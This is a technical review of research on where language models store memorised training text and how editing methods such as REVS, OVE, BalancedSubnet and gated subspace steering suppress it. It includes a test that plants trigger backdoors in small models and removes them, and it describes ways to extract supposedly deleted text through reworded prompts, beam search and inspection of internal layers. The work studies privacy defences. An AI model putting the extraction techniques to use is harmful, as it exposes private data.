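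A later study points to the other end of the model. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed attention in one layer at a time in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 billion to 12 billion parameters. They made every position attend only to itself, so the layer could not bring in information from earlier tokens, and left the MLPs unchanged.

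Bypassing attention in any one of many later layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, particularly in the last quarter of the model, greatly reduced recitation but had little effect on standard tests of language and reasoning. Bypassing attention in an early layer made the model produce nonsense. The effect on recitation was weaker in larger models. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the later layers is mainly responsible for memorisation.

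This conclusion doesn't follow from the early-layer results, because a model that can't write coherent text can't recite either. Menta and colleagues also show mathematically that a change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, so the damage is weak evidence of what the early layers store. The late-layer results could reflect a small disturbance that stops recitation but leaves the test scores almost unchanged. A recitation fails if one token out of 32 or 50 is wrong, whereas several of the standard tests only require the model to rank the right answer above a few alternatives. Menta and colleagues also counted correct tokens one by one, but this only partly solves the problem, because one early mistake can change everything the model generates after it.

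Dentan and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two locations. They classify a memorised passage as guessed if its prefix largely determines the suffix, as in a repeating pattern, and as recalled otherwise. They examined which parts of Pythia's attention patterns their classifiers used to distinguish these groups.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, evidence for guessed text was strongest in the lower layers, where tokens in the suffix attended to similar text in the prefix. Evidence for recalled text was strongest in the last layers, where each token attended mainly to the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were computer code, which is easier to guess because of its strict syntax. They conclude that Stoehr and colleagues mostly located guessing, while Menta and colleagues located recall.

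This explanation can explain only part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues excluded every token the control model could guess, and still found the largest changes in early layers. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repeating patterns, and also found that memorisation was concentrated in early layers. The attention patterns that help a classifier recognise recalled text may also differ from those the language model needs to recall it.

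| Study | What the researchers measured | Where it was most pronounced |
|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | How sensitive the loss on memorised text is to each weight | Lower layers |
| Huang and colleagues | Which components of the control model could not replace the treatment model's | MLPs in layers 1 and 3, attention in layers 1 and 4 |
| Eichin and colleagues | Where training on a passage improves its prediction | Lower layers, especially MLPs |
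| Menta and colleagues | Loss of recitation without attention, where the model still worked | Last quarter of the layers |
| Dentan and colleagues | Which attention patterns distinguish recalled text | Last layers |

The first three studies concern the weights that training on a passage changes, or would change, while the other two concern how attention moves information as the model recites. A more likely explanation is that training stores passage-specific information mainly in early layers, and that later attention helps turn it into the exact next token. Pythia's recall of which sport an athlete plays follows a similar order, from early MLPs to later attention heads. If this explanation is right, bypassing later attention stops the model from reciting a passage without removing the passage from the model.

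### How training strengthens and erodes a memory

Eichin and colleagues studied how these memories form. Each training step changes the model's weights slightly, and that changes the loss on every passage, including passages that aren't in the current batch. They divided the change in a passage's loss among its causes, which are the training texts in the batch, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights towards zero) and momentum from earlier steps. For each cause,

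change in loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos θ

Φ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the training step, and its length measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights. The vector u is the part of the update that comes from this cause, and θ is the angle between Φ and u. The cosine of θ, which Eichin and colleagues call alignment, is positive if u improves the model's prediction of the passage, negative if u makes it worse, and zero if u has no effect.

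This division is exact if every training step is available. Eichin and colleagues had to approximate it for Pythia by simulating one training step at each of 33 checkpoints, using a batch from the end of the training data with their chosen passages added. They left out momentum because Pythia's developers did not publish the information needed to calculate it.

They used 32 recited passages, which had more than five copies in the training data, and 32 recollected passages, which had five or fewer. For comparison, they chose 64 passages that the model had not memorised, half with more than five copies and half with five or fewer.

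In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, the update from a recited passage had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that passage for most of training, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for unmemorised ones. Each exposure therefore moved the weights more directly towards predicting a memorised passage than an unmemorised one. The gap was present early in training, so it can't be only because the model had already memorised the passage. In the MLPs, memorised passages were about twice as aligned with their own updates as unmemorised ones were.

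The two kinds of memorised passage, recited and recollected, differed more in how the rest of the training data affected them. From about step 256, updates from other text increasingly worked against recited passages, while the average effect of these updates on recollected and unmemorised passages stayed near zero. Weight decay also worked against recited passages throughout training, but its effect on recollected passages faded in the second half.

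A simplified example with invented numbers shows why copies would then matter. Suppose both kinds of passage have a sensitivity of 2, and one copy produces an update of length 0.1. The copy lowers a recited passage's loss by 2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.08 if their alignment is 0.4, and a recollected passage's loss by 0.05 if their alignment is 0.25. Suppose also that the other text in each batch produces an update of length 1, with an alignment of −0.01 for the recited passage and zero for the recollected one. Each step without a copy then raises the recited passage's loss by 0.02, so four steps cancel the benefit of one copy, while the recollected passage keeps its smaller benefit. Memory fades far more slowly in a real model, but the recited passage would still need new copies to restore what other text erases.

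The harmful effects on recited passages were concentrated in layers 0 to 3 of 16. This is further evidence that recited passages share weights with ordinary text. If a neuron is inactive on a piece of text, training on that text barely changes the neuron's input or output vector. A passage stored entirely in neurons that are inactive on other text would therefore be safe from training on that text, though not from weight decay. But the effects could come partly from attention weights, which the model uses on all text, so they don't show how many neurons are shared.

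Eichin and colleagues conclude that recollected passages occupy parts of the model that other training hardly disturbs. That would fit passage-specific neurons, but the helpful and harmful effects of other training may instead cancel out. Unmemorised passages also had an average alignment near zero, so a near-zero average is not in itself a sign of protected storage. If some recollected passages are variants of common text, as Huang and colleagues argue, ordinary training data could also help to maintain them. Eichin and colleagues counted only exact copies of the 32-token continuation, so they would have missed a version with different punctuation.

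They found that the erosion was weaker in larger models. This could explain why larger models need fewer copies to memorise a passage. In Huang and colleagues' sample, the median frequency of memorised text fell from 40 occurrences per million training examples in the 160-million-parameter model to 9 per million in the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

To check their analysis, Eichin and colleagues used their measurements to predict which passages the 1-billion-parameter model would memorise. At step 10,000, a classifier that used only the loss was right 84.4% of the time, and adding their measurements raised this to 90.6%. The test involved only 128 passages.

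They also zeroed the weights that had contributed most to learning the 64 memorised passages. Zeroing about one weight in 50,000, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), stopped the model from reciting any of the passages exactly. The loss on unmemorised passages rose by less than 0.1. Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers, even though the memorised passages aligned most strongly with their own updates in the MLPs.

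Disabling a single attention head in layer 0 had nearly the same effect. The model could then recite only six of the 64 passages, but its loss on unmemorised text also rose by about 0.25, which reduces the typical probability of the correct token by 22%. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

These results show that memorised passages in the smaller models share a weak point, but not where each passage is stored. Eichin and colleagues chose the weights using all 64 passages and tested them on the same passages. They did not try to remove one passage and keep the others. The head in layer 0 may simply supply information needed to recite any of the passages.

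### Natural text and random strings

If memorised passages share neurons with ordinary language because they resemble it, a random string should be easier to separate from the rest of the model. *Memorization Sinks* describes a direct test. The researchers trained small models on 20,000 stories from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, plus 100 stories that they repeated 128 times. In a second version of the data, they attached random strings of tokens, called canaries, to the repeated stories. Researchers often use canaries to study memorisation because the strings can't occur anywhere else.

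The researchers then used pruning and integrated gradients to find the neurons behind the repeated text, and removed those neurons. Both methods damaged the model's predictions of new stories more when the target was a natural story than when it was a canary. Integrated gradients removed the canaries very effectively, but was much less successful with the stories.

This fits well with the results from shuffled text. A random string is harder to memorise because the model's knowledge of language hardly helps, and for the same reason the string's storage overlaps less with that knowledge. A deletion method can therefore look precise in tests on canaries and still fail on a memorised news article.

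*Memorization Sinks* also gives a theoretical reason to expect the overlap. Suppose a model has to produce an output of 1 for a memorised token, and can put weights on two features of the passage. One is a general feature, with an activation of 2, that the model also uses for other text. The other is specific to this passage and has an activation of 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent (the standard training method) increases each in proportion to its feature's activation. It ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, because

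0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1

The general feature then supplies 80% of the output. A weight of 1 on the specific feature alone would be equally accurate, and easy to delete, but it requires a larger total change to the weights, and gradient descent doesn't find it. The researchers prove a similar result for a simplified two-layer network without nonlinear functions. Real language models are far more complicated, but the same bias towards small weight changes could lead them to reuse existing neurons.

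### Separating memorisation during training

Normal training mixes memorised text and ordinary language in the same neurons, so researchers have tried to keep them apart from the start. The obvious method is to let repeated text update one group of neurons and all other text update another, but this makes the model worse at predicting new text, as described earlier. *Memorization Sinks* reports that removing the neurons for repeated text also damaged predictions of new text, and that the damage grew as training continued.

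Memorised text shares neurons with ordinary language because memorisation neurons and general neurons both stay active on all text, even though each group learns from only part of it. Suppose a common word needs a logit of 5, and a memorisation neuron happens to add 2 to it on ordinary text. The general neurons then learn to add only 3. Removing the memorisation neuron lowers the word's logit to 3, even though ordinary text never updated that neuron.

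Example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, avoids this dependence. Some neurons are active for every training example, and each example also has a fixed set of additional neurons that are active when the network trains on it. The general neurons can't come to rely on any one of these sets, because each set is usually switched off. Removing all the additional neurons after training also removes much of what the network had memorised about individual examples.

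*Memorization Sinks* adapts this idea to language models. In the small experiments, 70% of the MLP neurons in each layer were active on all text. The other 30% formed a pool of "sink" neurons, and each training sequence activated 30% of that pool. An identifier attached to each sequence determined which ones, so every copy of a repeated story activated the same sink neurons. Each story therefore had its own combination, but any two stories had about 30% of their sink neurons in common.

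Repeated text updates both the shared neurons and its own sink neurons. The shared neurons are also updated on every other sequence, which gradually overwrites what they learned about a particular story. Each sink neuron is switched off for 70% of other sequences, so it retains more. The researchers trained models on a story that appeared once every 40 steps. In normal training, the loss on the story fell after each appearance and then rose again as the model forgot it. With sink neurons, these swings were smaller later in training. Once the sink neurons predict the story well, its remaining loss is small, so further copies change the shared neurons less.

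Removing the sink neurons only partly removed the memorisation. In the small experiments, a normal model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. Removing the neurons raised this to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories. On new stories, the model without its sink neurons did about as well as a normal one.

The researchers also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text, with some repeated TinyStories. Removing the sink neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models still gained from the repetition, predicting new stories about as well as normal models trained on the repeated data.

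Closing half the gap in loss between new and repeated stories can leave a lot of memorisation. If the loss were 1.5 on new stories and 0.1 on repeated ones, removal might raise the loss on repeated stories to 0.8. The typical probability of the correct token would then be 45% in a repeated story, compared with 22% in a new one. A loss of this size would usually prevent long exact recitations, but some passages could be much better preserved than the average. The researchers have not yet checked whether carefully designed prompts could extract the text.

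The method also depends on recognising copies before training. In the small experiments, it still worked when 10% of the repeated stories had the wrong identifier, but was much less effective at 50%. Copies that differ in spacing, punctuation or names are harder to match than exact ones, and they are common among the texts that models memorise. A training sequence may also contain both a standard licence and original code, so one identifier for the whole sequence would not always be enough.

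The method worked less well when each sequence activated 70% of the sink neurons, because this gave less protection from other text. Smaller models also lost more of their ability to predict new text. The larger experiments used at most 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for Pythia, so it is unclear how well the separation would work in a full training run. Developers would also have to choose this design before training, so it cannot be applied to Pythia or other models that are already trained.

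## Editing memorised text out of a trained model

Developers have to build sink neurons into a model before training. In a model trained without them, the neurons that help to recite a passage usually help with other text too, so the type of edit matters as well as the choice of neurons. A developer can zero a neuron, change its output vector, or remove a direction or a set of weights spread over many neurons.

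### What each edit removes

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and an output vector of (2, 1). The first coordinate supports a memorised token and the second supports a useful one. The neuron contributes 3 × (2, 1) = (6, 3), and the other neurons in the layer together contribute (4, 5).

| Edit | This neuron | Other neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 3) | (4, 5) | (10, 8) |
| Zero the neuron | (0, 0) | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |
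| Change its output vector to (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (4, 5) | (4, 8) |
| Remove the first coordinate from every neuron | (0, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, 8) |

Zeroing the neuron also removes its support for the useful token, while changing its output vector keeps that support. Neither edit affects the support that other neurons give the memorised token. Removing the whole direction does affect it, but also stops every neuron in the layer from supporting that token on any text.

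Changing an output vector is also less precise than it looks in the table, because the new vector applies wherever the neuron fires. This hardly matters if the neuron fires only on one rare phrase. But if it fires throughout German text with an activation of 3, the edit subtracts 6 from the first coordinate at every token of every German document. Editing a context-active neuron is therefore riskier, because the memorised token is often an ordinary word that is also correct in other German sentences.

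### Zeroing neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried zeroing neurons in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They trained it further on emails from the company Enron, which US regulators had made public, and then tried to make it forget 20 phone numbers. They scored neurons with a version of integrated gradients that adds up a neuron's effect on every token of a private text. They then zeroed the neurons that were among the highest-scoring for the most texts.

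They measured the result by exposure:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

R is the set of possible phone numbers, and rank is the true number's position when they are sorted from most to least probable under the model. Exposure is highest when the true number ranks first, and it falls by 1 each time the rank doubles.

Zeroing 200 of the model's roughly 37,000 neurons reduced the average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, so a typical number ranked about 60 times lower. Perplexity on other Enron emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. But a copy of BERT that had never trained on the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the edited model retained a lot of information about the numbers.

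A bigger problem is that, in a control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced exposure from 15.54 to 12.48, more than half the reduction DEPN achieved. Much of the effect therefore didn't depend on which neurons were zeroed.

### Lowering a token's rank

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, change output vectors instead. Their targets are short pieces of private text, such as email addresses. Since an address is useless with parts missing, they edit only its two rarest tokens. For each of these tokens, REVS does the following:

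1. It projects each layer's MLP output onto the vocabulary and selects the layers where the token ranks highly.
2. Within a selected layer, it takes the neurons with the largest activations and picks those whose output vectors most favour the token.
3. It projects a chosen output vector onto the vocabulary, lowers the token's score, and converts the result back into an output vector. It repeats this until the token has dropped to a set rank, which for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J is around 37,500th out of 50,400.
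4. It moves on to further neurons until the token ranks low enough in the layer's output, or until it reaches a limit (30 neurons per layer in GPT-J).

Ashuach and colleagues tested this on 288 email addresses that GPT-J had memorised from the Pile, removing 50 at a time. Their efficacy score is 100 if at least one of the two tokens is no longer among the model's 100 most probable predictions. REVS scored 97.2 on average, and the model still reproduced 69.0% of the memorised addresses it was meant to keep. When they zeroed five neurons instead, efficacy was 73.8 and the model reproduced none of the addresses it was meant to keep. Even when they zeroed just one neuron, it reproduced only 31.9% of them.

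### Output Vector Editing, step by step

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to longer text. Its method, OVE, calculates each new output vector directly. The main version of OVE works within a fixed limit, so it makes far fewer changes than REVS, and it concentrates them on the positions in the passage where they should be most effective.

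They first checked which passages the model could recite. They searched 10 million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data for 20-token stretches that the model predicted well when given the true preceding tokens, and found 6,831 candidates. They then gave the model only the prefix and had it generate all 20 tokens. To pass, the output had to score at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share, with 1 for a perfect match. Only 634 candidates passed, and 336 of these were exact matches. Tests that supply the true preceding tokens, as Chang and colleagues' deletion benchmark does, can therefore greatly overstate what a model can recite.

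For each passage, OVE picks a target token from the continuation, skipping punctuation and common words such as "the". It scores each layer by

layer score = (u_t · m) / max_w (u_w · m)

where m is the layer's MLP output, u_t is the target token's unembedding vector, and the maximum is over every token w in the vocabulary. A score of 1 means that the layer favours the target above every other token. OVE keeps up to five layers that score above 0.2.

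Within each of these layers, the method takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual stream vector after the MLP. It then keeps a neuron only if the target token is among the 50 that its output vector promotes most or the 50 it suppresses most. This checks the neuron's direct effect, so it would miss a neuron that helps produce the passage only through later layers.

### Why the model carries out only part of the request

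Ideally, OVE would lower the target token's score and leave every other token's score alone. This is usually impossible because an output vector has far fewer coordinates than there are tokens. OVE therefore looks for the change Δv that comes closest, by minimising

(u_t · Δv − δ)² + Σ_{w≠t} (u_w · Δv)²

where δ is the requested change in the target's score per unit of activation. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

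Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output vector (2, 1) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 3. If we want to lower the first score by 3 without changing the other two, the least-squares solution is Δv = (−2, 1), which changes the output vector to (0, 2) and the scores to 0, 2 and 2. The first score falls by 2 instead of 3, the second rises by 1, and the third falls by 1.

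The edit has carried out two thirds of the request. Hakimi and colleagues call this fraction c_t, and it depends only on the target token and the unembedding matrix:

c_t = u_t · (UUᵀ)⁻¹ u_t

The columns of U are the unembedding vectors. The fractions for the whole vocabulary add up to the number of coordinates in an output vector. OLMo-7B has 4,096 coordinates and 50,304 token scores, so the average fraction is about 0.08.

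To compensate, OVE computes its edit for a much larger change than it needs. If a neuron supports the target, the requested contribution is 20 times as large in the opposite direction, and the edit multiplies the original contribution by 1 − 21c_t. If c_t is 0.2, a contribution of 6 becomes −19.2, which counts strongly against the token. If c_t is 0.03, it falls only to 2.2. In the single-position version of OVE, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a fraction of at least 0.2.

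The main version therefore chooses among all eligible tokens in the continuation. For each position, it divides the predicted fall in the target's score by the size of the weight change. It edits the position with the highest ratio, recalculates the ratios on the edited model, and repeats until it has made five output-vector updates.

Rare tokens were poor targets for OVE because less of the requested change takes effect for them. With one position and up to five updates, targeting the rarest token left 81% of passages recoverable, compared with 50% for the most editable token. However, Ashuach and colleagues found that rare tokens worked best for REVS. The difference is probably because REVS keeps adjusting each vector until the token reaches the required rank, whereas OVE makes one request and does not correct any shortfall.

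### How well it worked on OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues edited the model to remove each of the 634 passages separately, restoring the original weights between edits. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts to generate it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU. To measure damage, they found other text in which the original model correctly predicted the same target tokens, and counted how often the edited model got them wrong.

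| Edit | Average updates | Recoverable passages | Damage to the same tokens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, one position | 2.8 | 63.56% | 7.11% |
| OVE, several positions, up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 24.45% | 19.31% |
| OVE, several positions, up to 20 updates | 19.4 | 2.05% | 53.34% |
| REVS | 376 | 32.02% | 4.06% |
| Zeroing the neurons that OVE chose | 5.0 | 71.92% | 4.65% |
| Editing random neurons | 5.0 | 100.00% | 0.06% |

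With five updates, OVE leaves fewer passages recoverable than REVS but does almost five times as much damage to other uses of the same tokens. Using 20 updates stops nearly all the recitation, but the model also loses over half of its correct predictions of those tokens elsewhere.

The comparison with zeroing partly supports the reasoning in the (6, 3) example. Zeroing changed the model's predictions on random text about 3.5 times as much as OVE did, as expected if it also removes the neurons' useful contributions. But OVE did about four times as much damage to the target tokens. It often makes a neuron suppress a token whenever the neuron fires, rather than only removing the neuron's support for it.

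This also means the difference in recoverable passages, 24.45% against 71.92%, is not due to precision alone, because zeroing can't push against a token. The baseline is also weak because Hakimi and colleagues zeroed only about five neurons, which were selected for use in OVE. Chang and colleagues removed 0.5% of a model's neurons, which would be about 1,760 in OLMo-7B.

### Results on other models

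OVE's advantage over REVS disappeared on the other three models. Hakimi and colleagues used the same settings to test 205 passages on OLMo-1B and 300 on each of the other two. The table compares the five-update version of OVE with REVS and shows the change in loss on ordinary Wikipedia text.

| Model | Recoverable after OVE | Recoverable after REVS | Change in loss, OVE | Change in loss, REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
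| OLMo-1B | 90.2% | 36.1% | +0.0001 | +0.001 |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.7% | 14.0% | +0.045 | +0.011 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7% | 14.0% | 0.000 | +0.874 |

REVS seriously damaged Llama 2, raising its loss by 0.874, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. Some passages may therefore have become unrecoverable just because the model was worse at writing. On SmolLM, however, REVS stopped more recitation and did less harm to ordinary text.

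OVE's settings may suit OLMo-7B in particular, since Hakimi and colleagues chose them using 240 of the 634 passages in the main test. They didn't tune REVS for any of these models, and they applied it to one token per passage instead of two. The results are good evidence that changing a few output vectors can stop a model from reciting a passage, but not that OVE is generally better than REVS.

### Removing weights across the model

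Memorised text may also depend on individual weights scattered over many neurons. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways to find and delete such weights. One method, Subnet, learns a binary mask that selects a small set of weights needed for the memorised sequences, then sets those weights to zero.

Subnet has the same weakness as the localisation methods that use only the target passage, because it also marks weights that the model needs for other text. BalancedSubnet, the paper's main proposal, adds a penalty for marking weights that matter for sequences the model hasn't memorised, so the search favours weights that matter only for the memorised ones.

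Another of their methods, called Second Order Unlearning, uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as a weight changes. If the loss on a memorised sequence is already near its minimum, removing a weight w raises it by roughly

½ × curvature × w²

Deleting a weight of 2 with a curvature of 4 is therefore estimated to raise the loss by 8, while deleting a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 would raise it by 0.2. The method uses this kind of estimate to find and delete the weights that matter most to the memorised sequence. It has no penalty for making the model worse on other text.

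Sakarvadia and colleagues compared these methods on TinyMem, a set of small models that they trained to memorise known sequences. One model continues number sequences that follow a rule, and another learns from Wikipedia. In the backdoor test, they altered some training sequences so that the same repeated token always followed a trigger. The table gives results for four-layer models, with Hard Concrete as an example of a method that removes whole neurons.

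| Method | Number model: backdoors reproduced | Number model: accuracy | Wikipedia model: backdoors reproduced | Wikipedia model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.50% | 96.97% | 100% | 63.15 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.16% | 96.94% | 100% | 62.99 |
| Second Order Unlearning | 49.14% | 76.11% | 100% | 63.13 |
| Subnet | 1.10% | 61.63% | 96.83% | 109.78 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.00% | 96.79% | 0.00% | 71.86 |

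BalancedSubnet's penalty for harming other text helps. Subnet and BalancedSubnet both remove the backdoors from the number model, but Subnet lowers accuracy by 35 percentage points, while BalancedSubnet hardly changes it. On the Wikipedia model, BalancedSubnet is the only one of the 11 deletion methods that removes the backdoors, although it raises perplexity by 14%.

A backdoor, like a random canary, is probably much easier to edit out than a memorised article. Sakarvadia and colleagues also report that weight-based methods reduced memorisation more than neuron-based ones on Pythia models, which had memorised real text. Zhang and colleagues later tested many of these methods, along with their own, gated subspace steering, on two Pythia models and got a less consistent result.

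| Method | 2.8B: passages reproduced | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: passages reproduced | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.87% | 21.75 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| Zeroing neurons by activation size | 14.46% | 24.43 | 30.30% | 18.34 |
| Zeroing neurons by Slimming | 14.46% | 23.41 | 33.46% | 18.90 |
| BalancedSubnet | 5.94% | 31.52 | 86.73% | 17.15 |
| Gated subspace steering | 6.93% | 28.26 | 6.96% | 29.15 |

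On the smaller model, BalancedSubnet worked well but greatly raised perplexity. It had almost no effect on the larger model. Such a sharp drop in effectiveness may be due more to the settings than to the principle behind the method. On the larger model, simply zeroing neurons with large activations removed about two thirds of the recitation and slightly lowered perplexity. Neuron-level edits are therefore not always worse than weight-level ones, and no method in the table was best at both stopping recitation and preserving the model's other predictions.

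### Correcting activations as the model runs

Gated subspace steering, like Slonski's intervention, changes activations during generation and leaves the weights alone. It works on the residual stream vector h in one layer, which is layer 18 for the Pythia models. One direction, u, detects when to intervene, and another, v, determines the correction:

h′ = h − β(u · h)v, if |u · h| > ε

h′ = h otherwise

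β sets the strength and ε is the threshold. Suppose u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8), β = 0.5 and ε = 3. If h is (4, 1), the response u · h is 4, so the method subtracts 0.5 × 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (2.8, −0.6). If h is (2, 1), the response is below the threshold and nothing changes.

Zhang and colleagues find the two directions by comparing the main model with the less exposed reference model described earlier. Where the main model predicts a token better than the reference, they record h and the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to h. They then choose u and v so that u responds strongly at the positions where moving h against v most reduces that probability. They also scale u by its typical response at other positions so that it doesn't respond strongly everywhere.

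The main problem with editing a context-active neuron's output vector is that the edit applies at every token where the neuron fires. With the threshold, this correction can skip most of those tokens. On the small Wikipedia models in TinyMem, removing the threshold raised perplexity by 2.4 to 4.1 points, and the models recited no memorised text with or without it.

The threshold doesn't always distinguish memorised text from useful predictions. In another test, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia originally reproduced the next 20 tokens of 66.5% of passages. The method reduced this to 14.2% but raised perplexity from 22.35 to 24.90. A stricter version, which intervenes only from the second consecutive position above the threshold, left slightly more passages reproducible (17.5%) but raised perplexity only to 24.03. On personal records that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had seen eight times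 in fine-tuning, the ordinary version left 84% reproducible and the stricter one had no effect.

### Trying to recover the passage

Researchers often test an edit with the original prefix and greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. The model can stop reproducing a passage under this test just because one wrong token has become slightly more probable than the right one. Beam search, which keeps several likely continuations, and random sampling, which sometimes chooses the second or third most probable token, are harder tests for an edit to pass. The 21 attempts in Hakimi and colleagues' test were one greedy output, five beam search outputs and 15 random samples.

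The extra attempts reversed the ranking of the two main methods on OLMo-7B. Under greedy decoding, 12.62% of passages were recoverable after REVS and 14.51% after OVE with five updates. With all 21 attempts, the figures were 32.02% and 24.45%. On a subset of 100 passages, increasing the attempts to 76 raised the figure from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for OVE. Both figures would probably rise further with more attempts.

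In one case, Hakimi and colleagues used a version of OVE that promotes the end-of-text token. Given the start of a passage from *Paradise Lost*, the edited model stopped immediately under greedy decoding, but beam search still recovered all 20 tokens.

Altered prefixes are just as important, because people who want a passage won't necessarily use the prompt the developer tested. DEPN did much worse when the wording changed. Zeroing the neurons reduced exposure by 2.75 with "Contact me at", the phrase before the phone numbers in the training data, but by only 0.49 with "Call me at" and 0.20 with "You can call me at". The neurons that Wu and colleagues zeroed seem to have mattered more to the phrase "Contact me at" than to the phone numbers.

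REVS was more robust to rewording. In a test on invented social security numbers, Ashuach and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B using one prompt for each number and then tried four others. Efficacy was 98.9 on the original prompts and 89.7 on the other four. But they had trained the model on all five prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the edit would work on wording the model had never seen with the number.

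They also inserted random characters into the original prompts for memorised web addresses and looked for the missing tokens in every layer. On a scale where 100 means the tokens weren't found in any layer, the unedited model scored 36 and REVS raised the score to 80. Two other unlearning methods lowered it to about 14, making the addresses easier to extract with an altered prompt than before the edit. Hakimi and colleagues tested OVE only with the original prefix, so their results don't show how well it resists altered ones.

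### Looking for damage in the right places

General tests can miss most of the damage from an edit. When Ashuach and colleagues used REVS to remove 50 web addresses from Llama 3 8B, the model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but it could reproduce only 30.9% of the other web addresses it had memorised. The figure for email addresses was higher, at 65.7%. A test of other memorised passages should therefore include text of the same kind as the target, as Chang and colleagues' results on postal addresses also suggest.

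The ordinary text used to test an edit must be chosen equally carefully. OVE with five updates changed scores on three standard tasks by less than 0.4 percentage points, even though the model got 19% of the same-token predictions wrong. In one example, it could no longer complete the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, because an edit for an unrelated passage had suppressed "de". If an edit changes a German neuron, the test should also include unfamiliar German text.

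Individually harmless edits can also damage a model when combined. Hakimi and colleagues applied OVE to the same 100 passages in three different orders without restoring the weights. Before editing, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.59.

| Method | Average rise in perplexity after 50 edits | Average rise after 100 edits | Range after 100 edits | Recoverable after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
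| OVE, up to 5 updates | 1.30 | 52.88 | 1.51 to 107.65 | 3.7% |
| OVE, up to 20 updates | 3.21 | 255.17 | 8.14 to 747.42 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 1.24 to 2.60 | 26.0% |

OVE's low recovery rates are misleading, because a badly damaged model can't reproduce much memorised text of any kind. In the order that did the least harm with five updates, 9% of passages were recoverable. In the other two orders, where perplexity rose by about 49 and 108, only 1% were. OVE makes far fewer updates than REVS, but each is much larger, and after 100 passages it had changed the weights about four times as much in total.

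Zeroing has a similar problem with large numbers of targets. Wu and colleagues zeroed 2,000 neurons to try to remove 1,000 phone numbers at once. Exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on other emails rose from 3.07 to 3.81. A developer who receives removal requests every week would need to repeat all the tests as edits accumulate, including those on passages removed earlier.

### Suppression and removal

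An edit suppresses a passage if the model no longer produces it under the conditions tested. It removes the passage if the weights no longer contain the information that training on the passage added. As Hase and colleagues suggest for facts, an edit in one layer can override information from another layer without removing it. The model could still use that information when a prompt bypasses the edited neurons.

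Gated subspace steering only suppresses memorised text, because the weights don't change and anyone who has them can switch the correction off. OVE probably does the same. It made 91% of its five-update edits in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, and 44% in the final layer alone, whereas several studies found that training on a passage mainly changes early layers. Hakimi and colleagues themselves claim only to suppress recitation.

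REVS edits more layers and is designed to leave less of the memorised text in the model. To check this, Ashuach and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary at every layer and looked for the removed tokens among the 100 highest and 100 lowest scores. They included the lowest because an unusually low score can also reveal which token an edit has suppressed. For GPT-J's email addresses, REVS scored 97.2 at the model's output but 81.1 when an attacker could inspect every layer, so some of the information was still detectable inside the model after it had almost disappeared from the output.

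Even a perfect score on this attack would not prove that the information is gone, because it can exist in a form that the vocabulary doesn't reveal. Text-matching tests also miss paraphrases, so a model could pass them and still state a passage's private facts in other words.

Huang and colleagues trained pairs of models in which only one model saw a given passage. Pairs like these would allow a stronger test of an edit. If the edit removed the passage from the model that saw it, both models should give the passage similar probabilities after any prompt and need about the same amount of further training to memorise it. If the edited model needed much less, that would suggest some of the memory had survived.

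Whether suppressing memorised text is enough depends on what access people have to the model. If they can only send prompts to a company's server, suppression that withstands many prompts and decoding methods may be enough. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can inspect the layers, undo a correction or train the model further.
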